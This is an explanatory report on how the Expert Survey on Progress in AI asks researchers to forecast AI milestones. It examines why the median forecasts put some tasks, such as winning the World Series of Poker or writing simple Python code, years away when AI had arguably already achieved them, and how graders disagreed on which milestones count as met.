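# AI milestones that researchers forecast years away after they had already been achieved

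## How the surveys ask researchers about AI milestones

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of surveys that ask published AI researchers when they expect AI to be capable of various tasks. Some questions are about broad capabilities, such as outperforming people at every task. A much longer list covers narrow tasks, such as winning at poker, folding laundry, writing a short sorting program, and transcribing speech in a noisy room. Each task description on that list is a milestone.

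The median forecast put a few of these milestones years away, although on some readings of the tasks, AI systems had already achieved them when researchers took the survey. Respondents may not have known how far their own field had come. The discrepancy could also come from the wording of the tasks or from the way individual answers were combined into a single date. Distinguishing between these explanations starts with the survey's design.

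### Who answers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has led the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as she writes in the group's *FAQ* on its methodology. The forecasts covered in this report come from the first three rounds. Her team takes the author lists of leading AI venues for the previous year, looks for email addresses and writes to everyone it can reach, rather than picking experts by reputation.

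For the 2016 round, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted authors from two major machine-learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). The 2022 round used the same two conferences, but AI Impacts randomly divided the authors between its own survey and another team's (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). The 2023 round added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), which roughly quadrupled the number of respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) covers both the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

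| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 3 May to 28 June | 12 June to 3 August | 5 to 24 October |
| Venues | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Invitations | 1,634 | about 4,271 | 20,066 (18,459 arrived) |
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Tasks on the list | 32 | 32 | 39 |
| Answers per task | at least 24 | roughly 100 (estimate) | around 250 |

The 2022 figure for answers per task is estimated from totals. Grace and colleagues started with 5,218 answers from 711 people to all the questions about timing, and removed about 220 during cleaning. Of the rest, 461 were about human-level AI and about 1,200 were about occupations such as truck driver and surgeon, which leaves about 3,300 answers for 32 tasks. The same calculation for 2023 gives just under 260 answers per task, close to the published figure.

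The makeup of the sample matters in a survey about the limits of current technology. The invitations described the topic only vaguely, as the future of AI progress, and in 2023 they offered each respondent $50 or an equivalent reward. The team compared random samples of people who did and did not respond. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. In 2016, too, most respondents worked in academia (82%, against 21% in industry, with some overlap). The survey therefore somewhat underrepresents the people closest to the large company laboratories, which are central to how it defines success.

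### What "feasible" means

Respondents estimate when a task will become feasible, not when a machine will first perform it in public. The questionnaire counts a task as feasible if any of the "best resourced labs" could get an AI system to do it within a year of deciding to try. Respondents should ignore whether a lab would actually want to.

A task is feasible now if one of the few laboratories with the most money, staff and computing power could have a working system within twelve months by making the task a priority today, even if nobody has built the system or wants it. For example, one of the milestones is to fold laundry as well and as fast as the median employee of a clothing store. If a leading laboratory could build a robot that does this within a year, the milestone counts as feasible today, even if the laboratory doesn't expect to make money from it.

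Under this definition, a milestone can be feasible well before any named system has publicly achieved it. The definition also makes the question harder to answer than it looks, because respondents have to judge what a very well-funded lab could do at short notice with existing techniques, which they can't quite do from the published literature alone.

### One milestone in two forms

One of the shortest milestones is "Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker." The World Series is a yearly set of tournaments in Las Vegas. Respondents see this sentence in one of two forms. The questionnaire, which AI Impacts released with its 2022 results, has the following boxes under each task.

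| Fixed-probabilities question | Fixed-years question |
|---|---|
| Years until the task is feasible with: | Chance that the task is feasible within: |
| a small chance (10%): ___ years | 10 years: ___ % |
| an even chance (50%): ___ years | 20 years: ___ % |
| a high chance (90%): ___ years | 50 years: ___ % |

Half the respondents, chosen at random, get one form of the question and half get the other, and each person keeps the same form throughout the survey. Grace and colleagues list the periods in the 2016 fixed-years question as 10, 25 and 50 years.

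The two forms ask about the same belief in different ways. Someone who thinks poker has an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years would write "10" in the middle box on the left, or "50" in the top box on the right. In practice, answers to the fixed-years question tend to imply later dates. The team does not know which form is more accurate, so it uses both and combines the answers.

Neither form has a box for "already feasible". A respondent who believes that AI can win at poker today would presumably enter zero in all three boxes on the left or 100% in all three on the right. Answers to the fixed-years question are especially ambiguous because its shortest period is ten years. Someone who thinks the task became feasible last year and someone who is certain that it will take another five years would both enter 100%. Respondents could say that a task is already done in two optional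 comment boxes after the last task, one on how they interpreted the questions and one on the considerations behind their answers.

Some respondents clearly misread the answer boxes. In 2023, 206 people gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time, which is impossible, since an event that has happened by 2033 has also happened by 2043. Some gave probabilities that added up to exactly 100, as if they had divided a single chance among the three periods. Grace and colleagues removed the falling sets, along with those that added up to 100 if the same person had also given falling probabilities elsewhere. Some respondents wrote a calendar year, such as 2033, instead of a number of years, and the team converted these answers.

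### A few tasks each, at random

In 2023, each respondent got four tasks, which the software chose at random from a list of 39 without regard to the person's field. The tasks include translation, speech, image recognition, board games, video games, robotics, programming, pop songs and mathematical theorems. Most of the answers about any given milestone therefore probably come from people who work on something else.

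Respondents could skip almost any question, but in 2023 those who saw a question answered it 96% of the time on average, excluding demographic, free-response and follow-up questions. AI Impacts told the 2022 respondents to expect the survey to take about 15 minutes. The tasks were one of its seven parts, which leaves perhaps two or three minutes to read several task descriptions and give three numbers for each. The median answer therefore reflects fairly well what AI researchers in general believe offhand, but it is a weaker guide to what specialists in each task would say.

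The random draw had one exception. In 2022, people who had taken part in the 2016 round, or in a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, received the questions they had answered before, so that AI Impacts could see how their views had changed.

### Two ways to state the result

The median answer is the middle one of the respondents' 50% dates, so half the respondents gave an earlier date and half a later one. It is easiest to calculate from the fixed-probabilities question, where each respondent writes down a 50% date.

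Each respondent has a smooth curve showing how their probability rises over the years, and the aggregate forecast is the average of these curves. Its 50% date is when the average curve reaches 50%, which can differ from the median answer.

The label "median" is easy to misread because it can refer to either the 50% date of the aggregate forecast or the median expert response. Grace and colleagues list a "median (years)" for every milestone of the 2016 round, which they calculated from the averaged curve, so it is the 50% date. A later evaluation of the same round, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, uses the median expert response. Two accounts of the same survey can therefore give different dates for the same milestone and both be correct.

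### Why the old tasks stay on the list

The 2022 and 2023 surveys repeated all 32 tasks from 2016, and the 2023 survey added seven more. Grace and colleagues kept the old tasks "regardless of whether the authors would judge them to be already achieved", and nothing in the questionnaire shows which tasks, if any, they considered achieved. A respondent in 2023 could therefore see a milestone that AI had passed years before on the same page, and in the same future tense, as one that nobody had come near.

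Grace explains in the AI Impacts FAQ that the team asks almost identical questions in every round so that it can report accurately how opinions change. Dropping a task once it seemed finished would end the comparison for that task. It would also require the team to decide whether a task had been achieved in the many cases where the wording is open to dispute.

The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) mentions minor edits to the milestone descriptions between 2016 and 2022 to keep them accurate. For example, one milestone is to outperform professional game testers on all Atari video games. In the 2016 description, some of these games "have posed problems" for deep Q-networks, the kind of system that had recently learned to play many of them. By 2022, the wording was "initially posed problems".

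Other notes stayed the same. In 2023, the milestone on recognising a new object after seeing a single picture of it still included the sentence "Currently, deep networks often need hundreds of examples in classification tasks". The references beside it date from 2015 and 2016. A respondent from another specialty had little reason to doubt that the sentence was still true, and it may have led some respondents to forecast later dates, though nobody seems to have tested how much.

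Keeping the list fixed let the team compare forecasts across surveys, as it had wanted. Between 2022 and 2023, the aggregate forecast moved earlier for 21 of the 32 shared tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. But when Grace and colleagues compared the two later surveys with the 2016 survey on 18 tasks, the expected date had moved further into the future for 15 of them.

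## Which achieved milestones were forecast late, and by how many years

In a survey from the summer of 2022, the median forecast for when AI would be good enough to win the World Series of Poker was 2027. An AI system called Pluribus had already beaten professional players, including a World Series champion, at Texas hold 'em in 2019.

The writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, reports this case and two more like it. He compared the 2016 and 2022 forecasts for all 32 tasks with what AI had since done, and three judges helped to decide which milestones AI had met and when. By their verdicts, AI had met three milestones before the 2022 survey opened:

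- Playing poker well enough to win the World Series. The judges dated this to 2019, and the median answer in 2022 was 2027.
- Grouping images of unfamiliar objects. A system trains on labelled pictures and then has to sort pictures of kinds of object that were missing from its training data. The judges dated this to 2021, and the median answer was 2025.
- Writing simple Python code. A system gets a definition of a sorted list and a few examples of quicksort, a standard sorting method, at work. It then has to write short, readable code that sorts a list. The judges dated this to 2021 as well, and the median answer was again 2025.

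Alexander says it is "hard and subjective" to work out when AI first achieved something. Of the three, he reports unanimous agreement among the judges only for poker. The verdicts depend on the exact wording of each task.

### How late the answers were

Measured from the year of the achievement, the 2022 median forecasts were eight years late for poker and four years late for image grouping and Python. This measure is a little unfair to the respondents, who could only give a number of years from the present. Someone who knew about Pluribus would still have answered 2022 and seemed three years late. The wait that respondents expected is a fairer measure, since the correct answer was zero years. The median expected wait was five years for poker and three years for each of the other two tasks.

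The same problem affects one of Alexander's statistics. His judges counted nine milestones that AI had met by the time he wrote, and he reports that respondents in 2022 had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening as early as they did. Three of the nine had happened before the survey, so any answer respondents could have given for those three would have been too late.

Respondents had done better in 2016 on two of the three tasks. Their median forecast for poker was 2019, which matched the judges' date, and for image grouping it was 2020.5, about half a year early. Their median forecast for Python was 2026, five years late.

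Between 2016 and 2022, respondents' expected wait fell from ten years to three for Python and from four and a half years to three for image grouping. For poker it rose from three years to five, despite Pluribus. The 2016 poker figure is unreliable, however, because some tasks in that round got only 24 answers. If the median comes from just one form of the question, it could reflect the views of about a dozen people.

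### The wider list of disputed milestones

Six other tasks are open to dispute:

- Making a realistic video of a scene from a new angle, after seeing a short video of it and building a 3D model.
- Transcribing speech in a noisy place, in a variety of accents, as well as a typical person.
- Learning to sort lists of numbers much longer than any in the training data. Here the system itself has to learn to sort, whereas in the Python task it writes a program.
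- Beating the best players of the strategy game StarCraft II at least half the time, given a video of the screen.
- Outperforming professional game testers on all Atari games.
- Outperforming novices on half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of practice.

| Milestone | 2016 median answer | 2022 median answer | 2023 aggregate forecast | Year AI met it, according to Alexander's judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
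| Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2028 or earlier | 2019 |
| Grouping images | 2020.5 | 2025 | 2028 or earlier | 2021 |
| Simple Python code | 2026 | 2025 | 2028 or earlier | 2021 |
| 3D scenes | 2026 | 2027 | 2033 or earlier | 2021 in one table, not met in two others |
| Speech transcription | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 or earlier | 2022 in one table, not met in two others |
| Sorting long lists | 2021 | 2027 | 2033 or earlier | 2022 |
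| StarCraft II | 2020 | 2025 | 2028 or earlier | Not met |
| All Atari games | 2026 | 2027 | 2033 or earlier | Not met |
| Half of Atari games, 20 minutes' practice | 2021 | 2027 | 2028 or earlier | Not met |

The 2023 column gives only upper limits, because Grace and colleagues plot the dates in a chart, from earliest to latest, without printing them. Respondents expected one of the new tasks, fine-tuning a language model without human help, to be feasible by 2028, so every task before it in the chart has a date of 2028 or earlier. The other three disputed milestones come after it, but they are among the 33 tasks that respondents expected within ten years. The column also shows a different kind of date from the two columns before it, so a change from 2025 to 2028 in the table is not evidence that respondents became more pessimistic.

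Alexander is inconsistent about 3D scenes and speech transcription. He gives a year of achievement for both in his table of the 2016 forecasts, but lists both as unmet in his table of the 2022 forecasts and in a third table that compares the two rounds. He doesn't explain the difference, and his count of nine achieved milestones leaves them out. If his date of 2021 for 3D scenes is right, it would be a fourth milestone that AI had met before the 2022 survey, whose respondents expected it to take another five years.

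Sorting, by contrast, appears to be one of five milestones that the judges credited to ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the 2022 survey closed. On that view, the 2022 respondents were wrong about how soon AI would reach the milestone, but only the 2023 respondents were forecasting something that AI had already done.

The judges considered StarCraft and both Atari tasks unmet, but at least two of the three had arguably been achieved. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of human StarCraft II players in 2019, and in 2020 the company's Agent57 scored above a human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard Atari set. These results may not satisfy the survey's wording, however.

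Small differences between the dates forecast in 2022 mean little, because respondents evidently favored round numbers. Half of the 32 tasks had a median answer of exactly five years (2027), and another six had ten years (2032). The five-year group included poker, folding laundry, assembling Lego sets and both Atari tasks. The earliest date, 2024, was for beating the best human players at new levels of the video game Angry Birds, which the judges thought AI still couldn't do in 2023. Alexander puts the correlation between the order in which respondents expected AI to achieve the tasks and the order in which it did at 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

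### Why published dates for the same task differ

The 2022 survey's forecast for when AI would write simple Python code has been published as both 2025 and 2027. Alexander uses 2025, which is the median answer. The 2027 date is probably the year when the aggregate forecast reaches 50%. That forecast also includes answers to the fixed-years question, which gave later dates.

In Alexander's example from a 2016 survey, the two forms of the question produced 50% dates six years apart for the same task. Respondents asked for the year when AI would have an even chance of classifying images chose 2020, while those asked for the probability for 2026 said 50%. Alexander's table lists 2020.5 for this task, which suggests that his medians come from the fixed-probabilities question alone.

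Tom Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them also involve judgement calls. Grace and colleagues first reported 2059 as the 2022 forecast for human-level performance on all tasks, then 2060 after small changes to their code and data cleaning. A one-year shift matters more for the Python milestone, which was expected in three years, than for an event nearly four decades away.

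### What changed after ChatGPT

The next survey took place in October 2023, almost a year after the release of ChatGPT. Respondents now expected much faster AI progress in general. The aggregate forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task had moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, but the forecasts for poker and image grouping had hardly changed.

Grace and colleagues compared the two rounds task by task, using only answers to the fixed-probabilities question. They used Yuen's test, which compares averages after discarding the highest and lowest answers, so a few people who write "never" can't dominate the result. The differences appear to be in years of waiting. A positive number means a shorter wait in 2023, as is clear from the result for human-level performance (+12.49). The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if opinion hadn't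 changed.

| Milestone | Median wait in 2022 (years) | Fall in average wait by 2023 (years) | Confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech transcription | 5 | 2.74 | 1.06 to 4.41 | .01 |
| Simple Python code | 3 | 2.52 | −0.65 to 5.69 | .08 |
| 3D scenes | 5 | 1.90 | 0.15 to 3.65 | .04 |
| Half of Atari games, 20 minutes' practice | 5 | 1.60 | −0.37 to 3.56 | .10 |
| Poker | 5 | 1.04 | −1.44 to 3.52 | .37 |
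| Sorting long lists | 5 | 0.85 | −2.06 to 3.75 | .56 |
| Grouping images | 3 | 0.23 | −1.79 to 2.25 | .81 |
| All Atari games | 5 | −0.44 | −2.67 to 1.80 | .70 |
| StarCraft II | 3 | −0.45 | −1.81 to 0.92 | .52 |

About fourteen months passed between the surveys, so if respondents had kept the same calendar date in mind, the wait would have fallen by about 1.2 years. The wait for poker fell by close to that, so its expected date stayed roughly the same. The wait for image grouping barely fell, so its expected date moved about a year later. The expected dates for StarCraft and the harder Atari task moved more than a year and a half later. The expected date for Python moved more than a year earlier, and in the 2023 aggregate forecast it was the earliest of all 39 tasks.

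The aggregate forecasts, which include the other half of the respondents, seem to have moved similarly. Grace and colleagues rank the tasks in a chart by how far their dates shifted. Judging by that order, poker, image grouping, sorting, StarCraft and both Atari tasks were among the 11 tasks whose dates moved later, and Python was among the 21 whose dates moved earlier.

These comparisons are imprecise because only half the respondents got the fixed-probabilities question, which leaves roughly 50 answers per task in 2022 and 125 in 2023. A large p-value therefore doesn't show that opinion stayed the same. But the intervals make it unlikely that most respondents had learned by 2023 that AI could already win at poker or group images. If they had, the expected wait should have dropped to almost nothing, a fall of about five years for poker and three for image grouping. The intervals end at falls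 of 3.5 and 2.25 years. The interval for Python is wide enough to include a drop to almost nothing, so the test can't show whether most respondents had learned of that milestone.

A change in who took the survey is unlikely to explain the results. The 2023 round added four publication venues, but for eight of the nine disputed milestones, researchers who had published at the two original conferences and those who had published only in the new venues gave dates within about half a year of each other. For the ninth, beating professional testers on all Atari games, the two groups' dates were 4.5 years apart.

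Across all 32 tasks, the change was statistically significant at the usual 5% level for seven, where chance alone would produce one or two. Four of the seven involve language:

- answering open-ended factual questions
- answering questions with no settled answer
- writing a bestseller
- translating speech in a new language after learning it from subtitled films

The remaining milestones are transcription, 3D scenes and a 5-kilometre race for robots. Respondents seem to have revised their forecasts mostly for the kinds of task that ChatGPT had drawn attention to, and much less for older results in games and vision.

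By October 2023, Alexander's judges considered nine milestones achieved, up from three. The table below covers the five that are not in the tables above, along with three related tasks that the judges considered unmet.

| Milestone | 2016 median answer | 2022 median answer | Fall in average wait by 2023 (years) | Year AI met it, according to the judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert, using the web | 2021 | 2026.5 | 1.60 | 2022 |
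| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert, using the web | 2026 | 2027 | 2.25 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | 5.00 | 2022 |
| Explain an AI's moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 1.76 | 2022 |
| Write a high-grade school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 1.24 | 2023 |
| Beat the best Go players after no more practice games than they have had | 2024.5 | 2032 | 1.55 | Not met |
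| Recognise a new object after seeing one picture | 2024 | 2027 | 1.20 | Not met |
| Read text aloud as well as a voice actor | 2026 | 2027 | 1.92 | Not met |

The largest fall in the median wait in this table is five years, for questions with no settled answer, such as what causes the demographic transition. That is only half of the ten-year wait forecast in 2022. The wait for school essays, which ChatGPT's users were producing in large numbers by then, fell by 1.24 years, about as much as the passage of time would explain.

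### The 2019 and 2024 surveys

The 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues offers fewer chances to find late forecasts of this kind. According to Grace and colleagues, it went to 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 took part. Of the three milestones that Alexander's judges dated to before the 2022 survey, AI had reached only the poker one by the end of 2019. It reached the other two in 2021, after the researchers had made their forecasts.

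AI Impacts has since published the results of the 2024 round in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", suggests that respondents again expected faster progress overall. The forecasts for poker and image grouping may not have moved earlier, since they did not in 2023, when the forecast for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier.

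## What it takes for a milestone to count as already achieved

According to Alexander's judges, AI had met three milestones before the 2022 survey opened. Someone else could accept every fact about the systems involved and still count one, or eleven, because there are at least four standards for what counts as achieved:

- Feasible: a leading lab could do the task within a year, which is the survey's own standard.
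- Demonstrated: a named system has publicly done the task, on a reasonable reading of the description.
- Demonstrated in full: a named system has publicly done the task and met every condition in the description.
- In ordinary use: people outside the lab regularly use AI for the task.

A task that a system has demonstrated in full also counts as demonstrated and feasible, but ordinary use doesn't fit into this order. Pluribus beat professional poker players, but it was a research system that the public never used. By contrast, people were soon using ChatGPT to write school essays, but Patrick Levermore of the research group Rethink Priorities at first marked that milestone as unmet because he could find no public report of an essay written entirely by ChatGPT that had earned high marks. His evaluation, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, is the other main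 attempt to grade the list.

ChatGPT also illustrates the difference between a feasible milestone and a demonstrated one. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, less than six months after the 2022 survey opened. Everything ChatGPT could do at release was therefore feasible when the survey began, because a leading lab had it working within a year.

### Angry Birds

Playing new levels of Angry Birds better than the best human players may have been feasible for AI for years without anyone demonstrating it. In the game, players launch birds at structures to destroy the pigs inside. In 2016, the median forecasts were a 50% chance of reaching the milestone within four years and a 90% chance within six. It still hadn't happened by 2022, and the median forecast had moved to 2024.

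AIBIRDS, a contest for programs that play Angry Birds, has the same long-term goal, according to the 2023 competition list of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), which has hosted the contest. The contest's organisers consider the problem difficult because a program has to predict a shot's physical effects without complete knowledge of the game world, and then choose among infinitely many possible shots.

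*The 2017 AIBIRDS Competition* (2018) describes the contest's match between people and machines. Each person gets ten minutes to play four new levels. The four semi-finalist programs then play the same levels with the same time limit, and the highest total score wins. Sebastian Rudolph had the best human score in 2017, and TU Dresden's *Sebastian Rudolph wins Angry Birds competition at AI conference* (2017) reports that humanity "remains undefeated by artificial intelligence" at the game. The human players were conference attendees, so a program could have won the match without meeting the milestone.

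Five years later, the blog post *Angry AI Birds* (December 2022) quoted the contest's website as saying that none of the best programs "comes close to good human players". No program based on deep learning had reached the semi-finals. Most programs looked for a good shot with the current bird and didn't plan ahead.

Research benchmarks support the same conclusion. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) describes one called Phy-Q, which has 75 types of Angry Birds level covering 15 physical concepts. A score of 0 matches random play, and 100 matches the average person. The programs its creators tested, including some past AIBIRDS contestants, scored 14 at most.

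*DeepPHY* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well general-purpose AI models that can interpret images play Angry Birds. The models saw a screenshot and a list of the available birds, and had to write a command with the angle and power of each shot. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 41% of the 34 levels, compared with 65% for human non-experts.

It isn't clear whether the AIBIRDS contest still exists. IJCAI scheduled an edition for August 2023, with a standard track and one in which the organisers changed the game during the competition. The contest doesn't appear in IJCAI's *Challenges and Competitions* (2024) or its *Competitions and Challenges* (2025), though it may have moved elsewhere or taken a break.

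This evidence suggests that nobody had demonstrated the milestone when Alexander and Levermore graded the list in 2023. It is much weaker evidence about whether the milestone was feasible. The models in the 2025 test had no special training on the game, and no leading lab is known to have made a serious attempt. Levermore thinks this lack of interest mostly explains why AI hadn't won. The game looks well suited to learning by trial and error, because the inputs are simple and each shot's success is easy to measure. But the deep-learning programs that entered the contest performed poorly.

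Levermore also considered four unmet tasks: Angry Birds, one of the Atari tasks, folding laundry, and beating the best Go players with limited practice. He guessed there was a 40% to 50% chance that top labs would have achieved two of the four if they had attempted them a year earlier. He had considered the question for less than 15 minutes and said he didn't put much weight on the answer.

The choice of standard can change whether a forecast counts as right or wrong. Alexander describes Angry Birds as the one task for which the 2016 respondents' 90% date had passed without success. But if a leading lab could have done it by then with a year's work, those respondents were right. The 2022 respondents expected it to take another two years, so their forecast would have been too late rather than too early.

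### Which clauses cause the disputes

For most other disputed milestones, the disagreement is about the description of the task. Three kinds of clause cause most of the trouble.

Many descriptions require AI to match human performance, but depending on the task, the standard is a typical person, a novice, a professional or the best in the world. Alexander at first planned to mark speech transcription as unmet because he remembered the standard as the best human transcribers. Levermore pointed out that the description requires only the performance of a typical human, and Alexander withdrew the objection. For StarCraft, "the best human players" could mean professionals in general or the very best player, and Levermore changed his verdict after deciding that it meant the very best.

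Other clauses limit what the system is given, such as the definition and examples in the Python task. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts objected that language models don't qualify because they learn from large amounts of public code, which includes finished quicksort programs. Levermore thought "given" refers to what the system receives after training, when someone asks it to do the task. He pointed to the StarCraft milestone, where the system is "given" a video of the screen, and saw no reason why the system couldn't learn from other material before the match.

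Milestones that include words such as "any" and "all" are hard to test. One such milestone is to explain an AI's choice of moves in "any computer game that can be played well by a machine". Levermore played Scrabble with ChatGPT, which explained its moves well. He then asked it to imagine watching an AI play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, and it clearly explained what the AI was doing and why. After these two trials, he was "just about convinced enough" to mark the milestone as met. A stricter grader would want to see many more games, and explanations of moves that another system had actually made.

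Some of these disputes matter less if a milestone only has to be feasible. The StarCraft description requires a system to read the game from screen images, which AlphaStar didn't do, but a lab might have been able to add that ability within a year. The same argument could apply to any condition that a system's developers had no reason to meet. Alexander accepted that a year of concerted effort might have been enough for StarCraft, but considered this speculative.

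### How paraphrases change the standard

Both graders use short labels for the tasks in their tables, and some labels make a task sound easier or harder than it is.

| Milestone | What the survey requires | Label in the table | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Atari games | Outperform professional game testers | Beat the "best human" players (Alexander) | Harder |
| Folding laundry | Match the median clothing store employee | Match the "best humans" (Alexander) | Harder |
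| Speech transcription | Match a typical person in a noisy place | Match "a human", with no mention of noise (Alexander) | Easier |
| School history essay | Earn a high grade | "Write an essay" (Alexander) | Easier |
| Sorting long lists | Sort lists much longer than any in the training data | Sort "very large lists" (Levermore) | Easier |

The Atari label also leaves out the word "all", which makes the task easier in one respect and harder in another.

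The labels may not show what standard the graders applied. Alexander mentions high grades in the text of his essay, for instance, and Levermore gives full descriptions in an appendix. Both marked Atari and laundry as unmet, so the harder wording made no difference in 2023, but it could mislead anyone who updates the table later. A robot that folds clothes as well as an average shop assistant would meet the survey's milestone but not the one in Alexander's table.

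### Levermore's grading

Levermore graded the 2016 forecasts, using only the answers to the fixed-probabilities question. He replaced "feasible" with a standard he could check, namely whether an AI system had publicly met the milestone. He compared the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey with public results up to February 2023, about six and a half years after it, to allow for the year a lab may take to build a system.

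Levermore concluded that AI had met 10 of the 32 milestones. His 90% confidence interval was 7 to 15, so he thought several of his verdicts could well be wrong. He estimated that the respondents had expected it to meet about nine. He considers his count conservative because labs may have undisclosed systems and some feasible tasks may not have been attempted.

He then calculated a Brier score, which measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. For each milestone, the outcome is 1 if AI met it and 0 if not. The score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Respondents gave the poker milestone a 90% chance, and AI met it, which adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the total. They gave the milestone for explaining an AI's moves about a 10% chance. If AI also met that one, it adds (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. A 50% forecast adds 0.25 whether or not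 AI met the milestone.

Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest of the three probabilities in the question, or up to 10% if it was lower than that. His first score was 0.19. Two days after publishing it, he changed two verdicts in response to Alexander's comments: StarCraft from met to unmet, and explaining moves from unmet to met. The score rose to 0.21. He later agreed that Microsoft's Bing chatbot could write a good enough school essay. He left that milestone out because it came after his cutoff, but said that including it would give 0.24. His table of forecasts is enough to reproduce all three scores:

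| Forecast and outcome | Points each | Milestones, first version | Milestones, revised | Milestones, with the essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, met | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50%, met or unmet | 0.25 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 10%, met | 0.81 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 10%, unmet | 0.01 | 19 | 18 | 17 |
| Total points | | 6.00 | 6.80 | 7.60 |
| Brier score (total ÷ 32) | | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

The verdict on StarCraft didn't affect the score, because a 50% forecast scores the same whether or not the milestone was met. The change from 0.19 to 0.21 came entirely from the verdict on explaining moves, which Levermore had tested on two games. The number of milestones met stayed at ten because he had added one and removed one.

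In the first version, Levermore judged that the respondents had done "a fairly good job", and he thought the revision weakened this conclusion only slightly. For comparison, a forecaster who gave everything a 50% chance would score 0.25, and one who chose probabilities at random would average 0.33. He calculated in the revision that the respondents would have scored 0.26 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every milestone sooner by the same factor.

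He also shuffled the forecasts among the tasks once and got 0.31, which was unlucky. With his revised verdicts and rounding, the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. The respondents' score of 0.21 was better, so they had some idea of which tasks would come first. But a forecaster who knew in advance only that AI would meet 31% of the tasks, and gave every task a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21.

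Levermore thought his rounding was unfair to the respondents, but it doesn't seem to have hurt them overall. Drawing a straight line between the dates for each task, instead of rounding down, gives a score of about 0.22. The respondents do better on tasks such as Python but worse on Angry Birds, where their forecast rises from 50% to 80%.

### Where the two graders agree

Levermore and Alexander agreed that AI had not met 20 of the 32 milestones as of 2023. The other 12 are below.

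| Milestone | Levermore, first version | Levermore, revised | Alexander, 2016 table | Alexander, 2022 table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | Met | Met | 2019 | 2019 |
| Grouping images | Met | Met | 2021 | 2021 |
| Simple Python code | Met | Met | 2021 | 2021 |
| Sorting long lists | Met | Met | 2022 | 2022 |
| Simple factual questions | Met | Met | 2022 | 2022 |
| Open-ended factual questions | Met | Met | 2022 | 2022 |
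| Questions with no settled answer | Met | Met | 2022 | 2022 |
| Explaining an AI's moves | Not met | Met | 2022 | 2022 |
| 3D scenes | Met | Met | 2021 | Not met |
| Speech transcription | Met | Met | 2022 | Not met |
| School history essay | Not met | Not met | 2023 | 2023 |
| StarCraft II | Met | Not met | Not met | Not met |

Levermore's revised verdicts match Alexander's 2022 table on 29 of the 32 tasks. They match the 2016 table on 31, all except the school essay, which Levermore later accepted. Most of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from Alexander's inconsistency about 3D scenes and transcription.

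The match is weaker evidence than two independent verdicts would be, because the two men discussed theirs before Alexander published his. Alexander changed Levermore's mind about StarCraft and explaining moves, and Levermore changed Alexander's about transcription. They also differ on when AI achieved sorting. Alexander's judges seem to have credited ChatGPT, while Levermore relied on a machine-learning sorting algorithm published in 2020. If that algorithm counts, sorting is another milestone that AI had met before the 2022 survey.

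### How many milestones AI had met by June 2022

The number of milestones that AI had already met when the 2022 survey opened depends heavily on the standard.

| Standard | Milestones met | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| In ordinary use | 0 or 1 | Possibly Python |
| Demonstrated in full | 1 or 2 | Poker, and possibly grouping images |
| Demonstrated | 3 to 5 | Poker, grouping images and Python, and possibly 3D scenes and sorting |
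| Feasible | At least 9 to 11 | All the milestones in the previous table except StarCraft, with 3D scenes and transcription in doubt |

The Python milestone is the only one that might count as being in ordinary use, because programmers had been trying a preview version of GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, since 2021. It no longer qualifies for the row below if the system must not have seen finished quicksort programs in training. The poker milestone has the strongest case for having been demonstrated in full, since all three of Alexander's judges accepted it.

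The feasible count comes to eleven milestones. It includes the three that Alexander's judges dated to before the survey, the five that they credited to ChatGPT, and the school essay, which Levermore thought the Bing chatbot could manage in early 2023. The other two are 3D scenes and transcription, on which Alexander's tables disagree. Levermore's evidence for transcription was Whisper, a speech recognition system that OpenAI released in September 2022. The count has no clear upper limit, because Angry Birds and other tasks that no leading lab had seriously attempted may also have been feasible.

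The feasible count matters for one of Alexander's arguments. He considers whether respondents gave late dates for poker because it was strange to see a finished task on the list. To check, he looks at the five ChatGPT milestones, which AI had not yet achieved at the time of the survey. He says the correct answer for these was "basically immediately", but respondents expected them to take four to ten years. By the survey's own definition, however, all five were already feasible, so the correct answer was zero years, as it was for poker.

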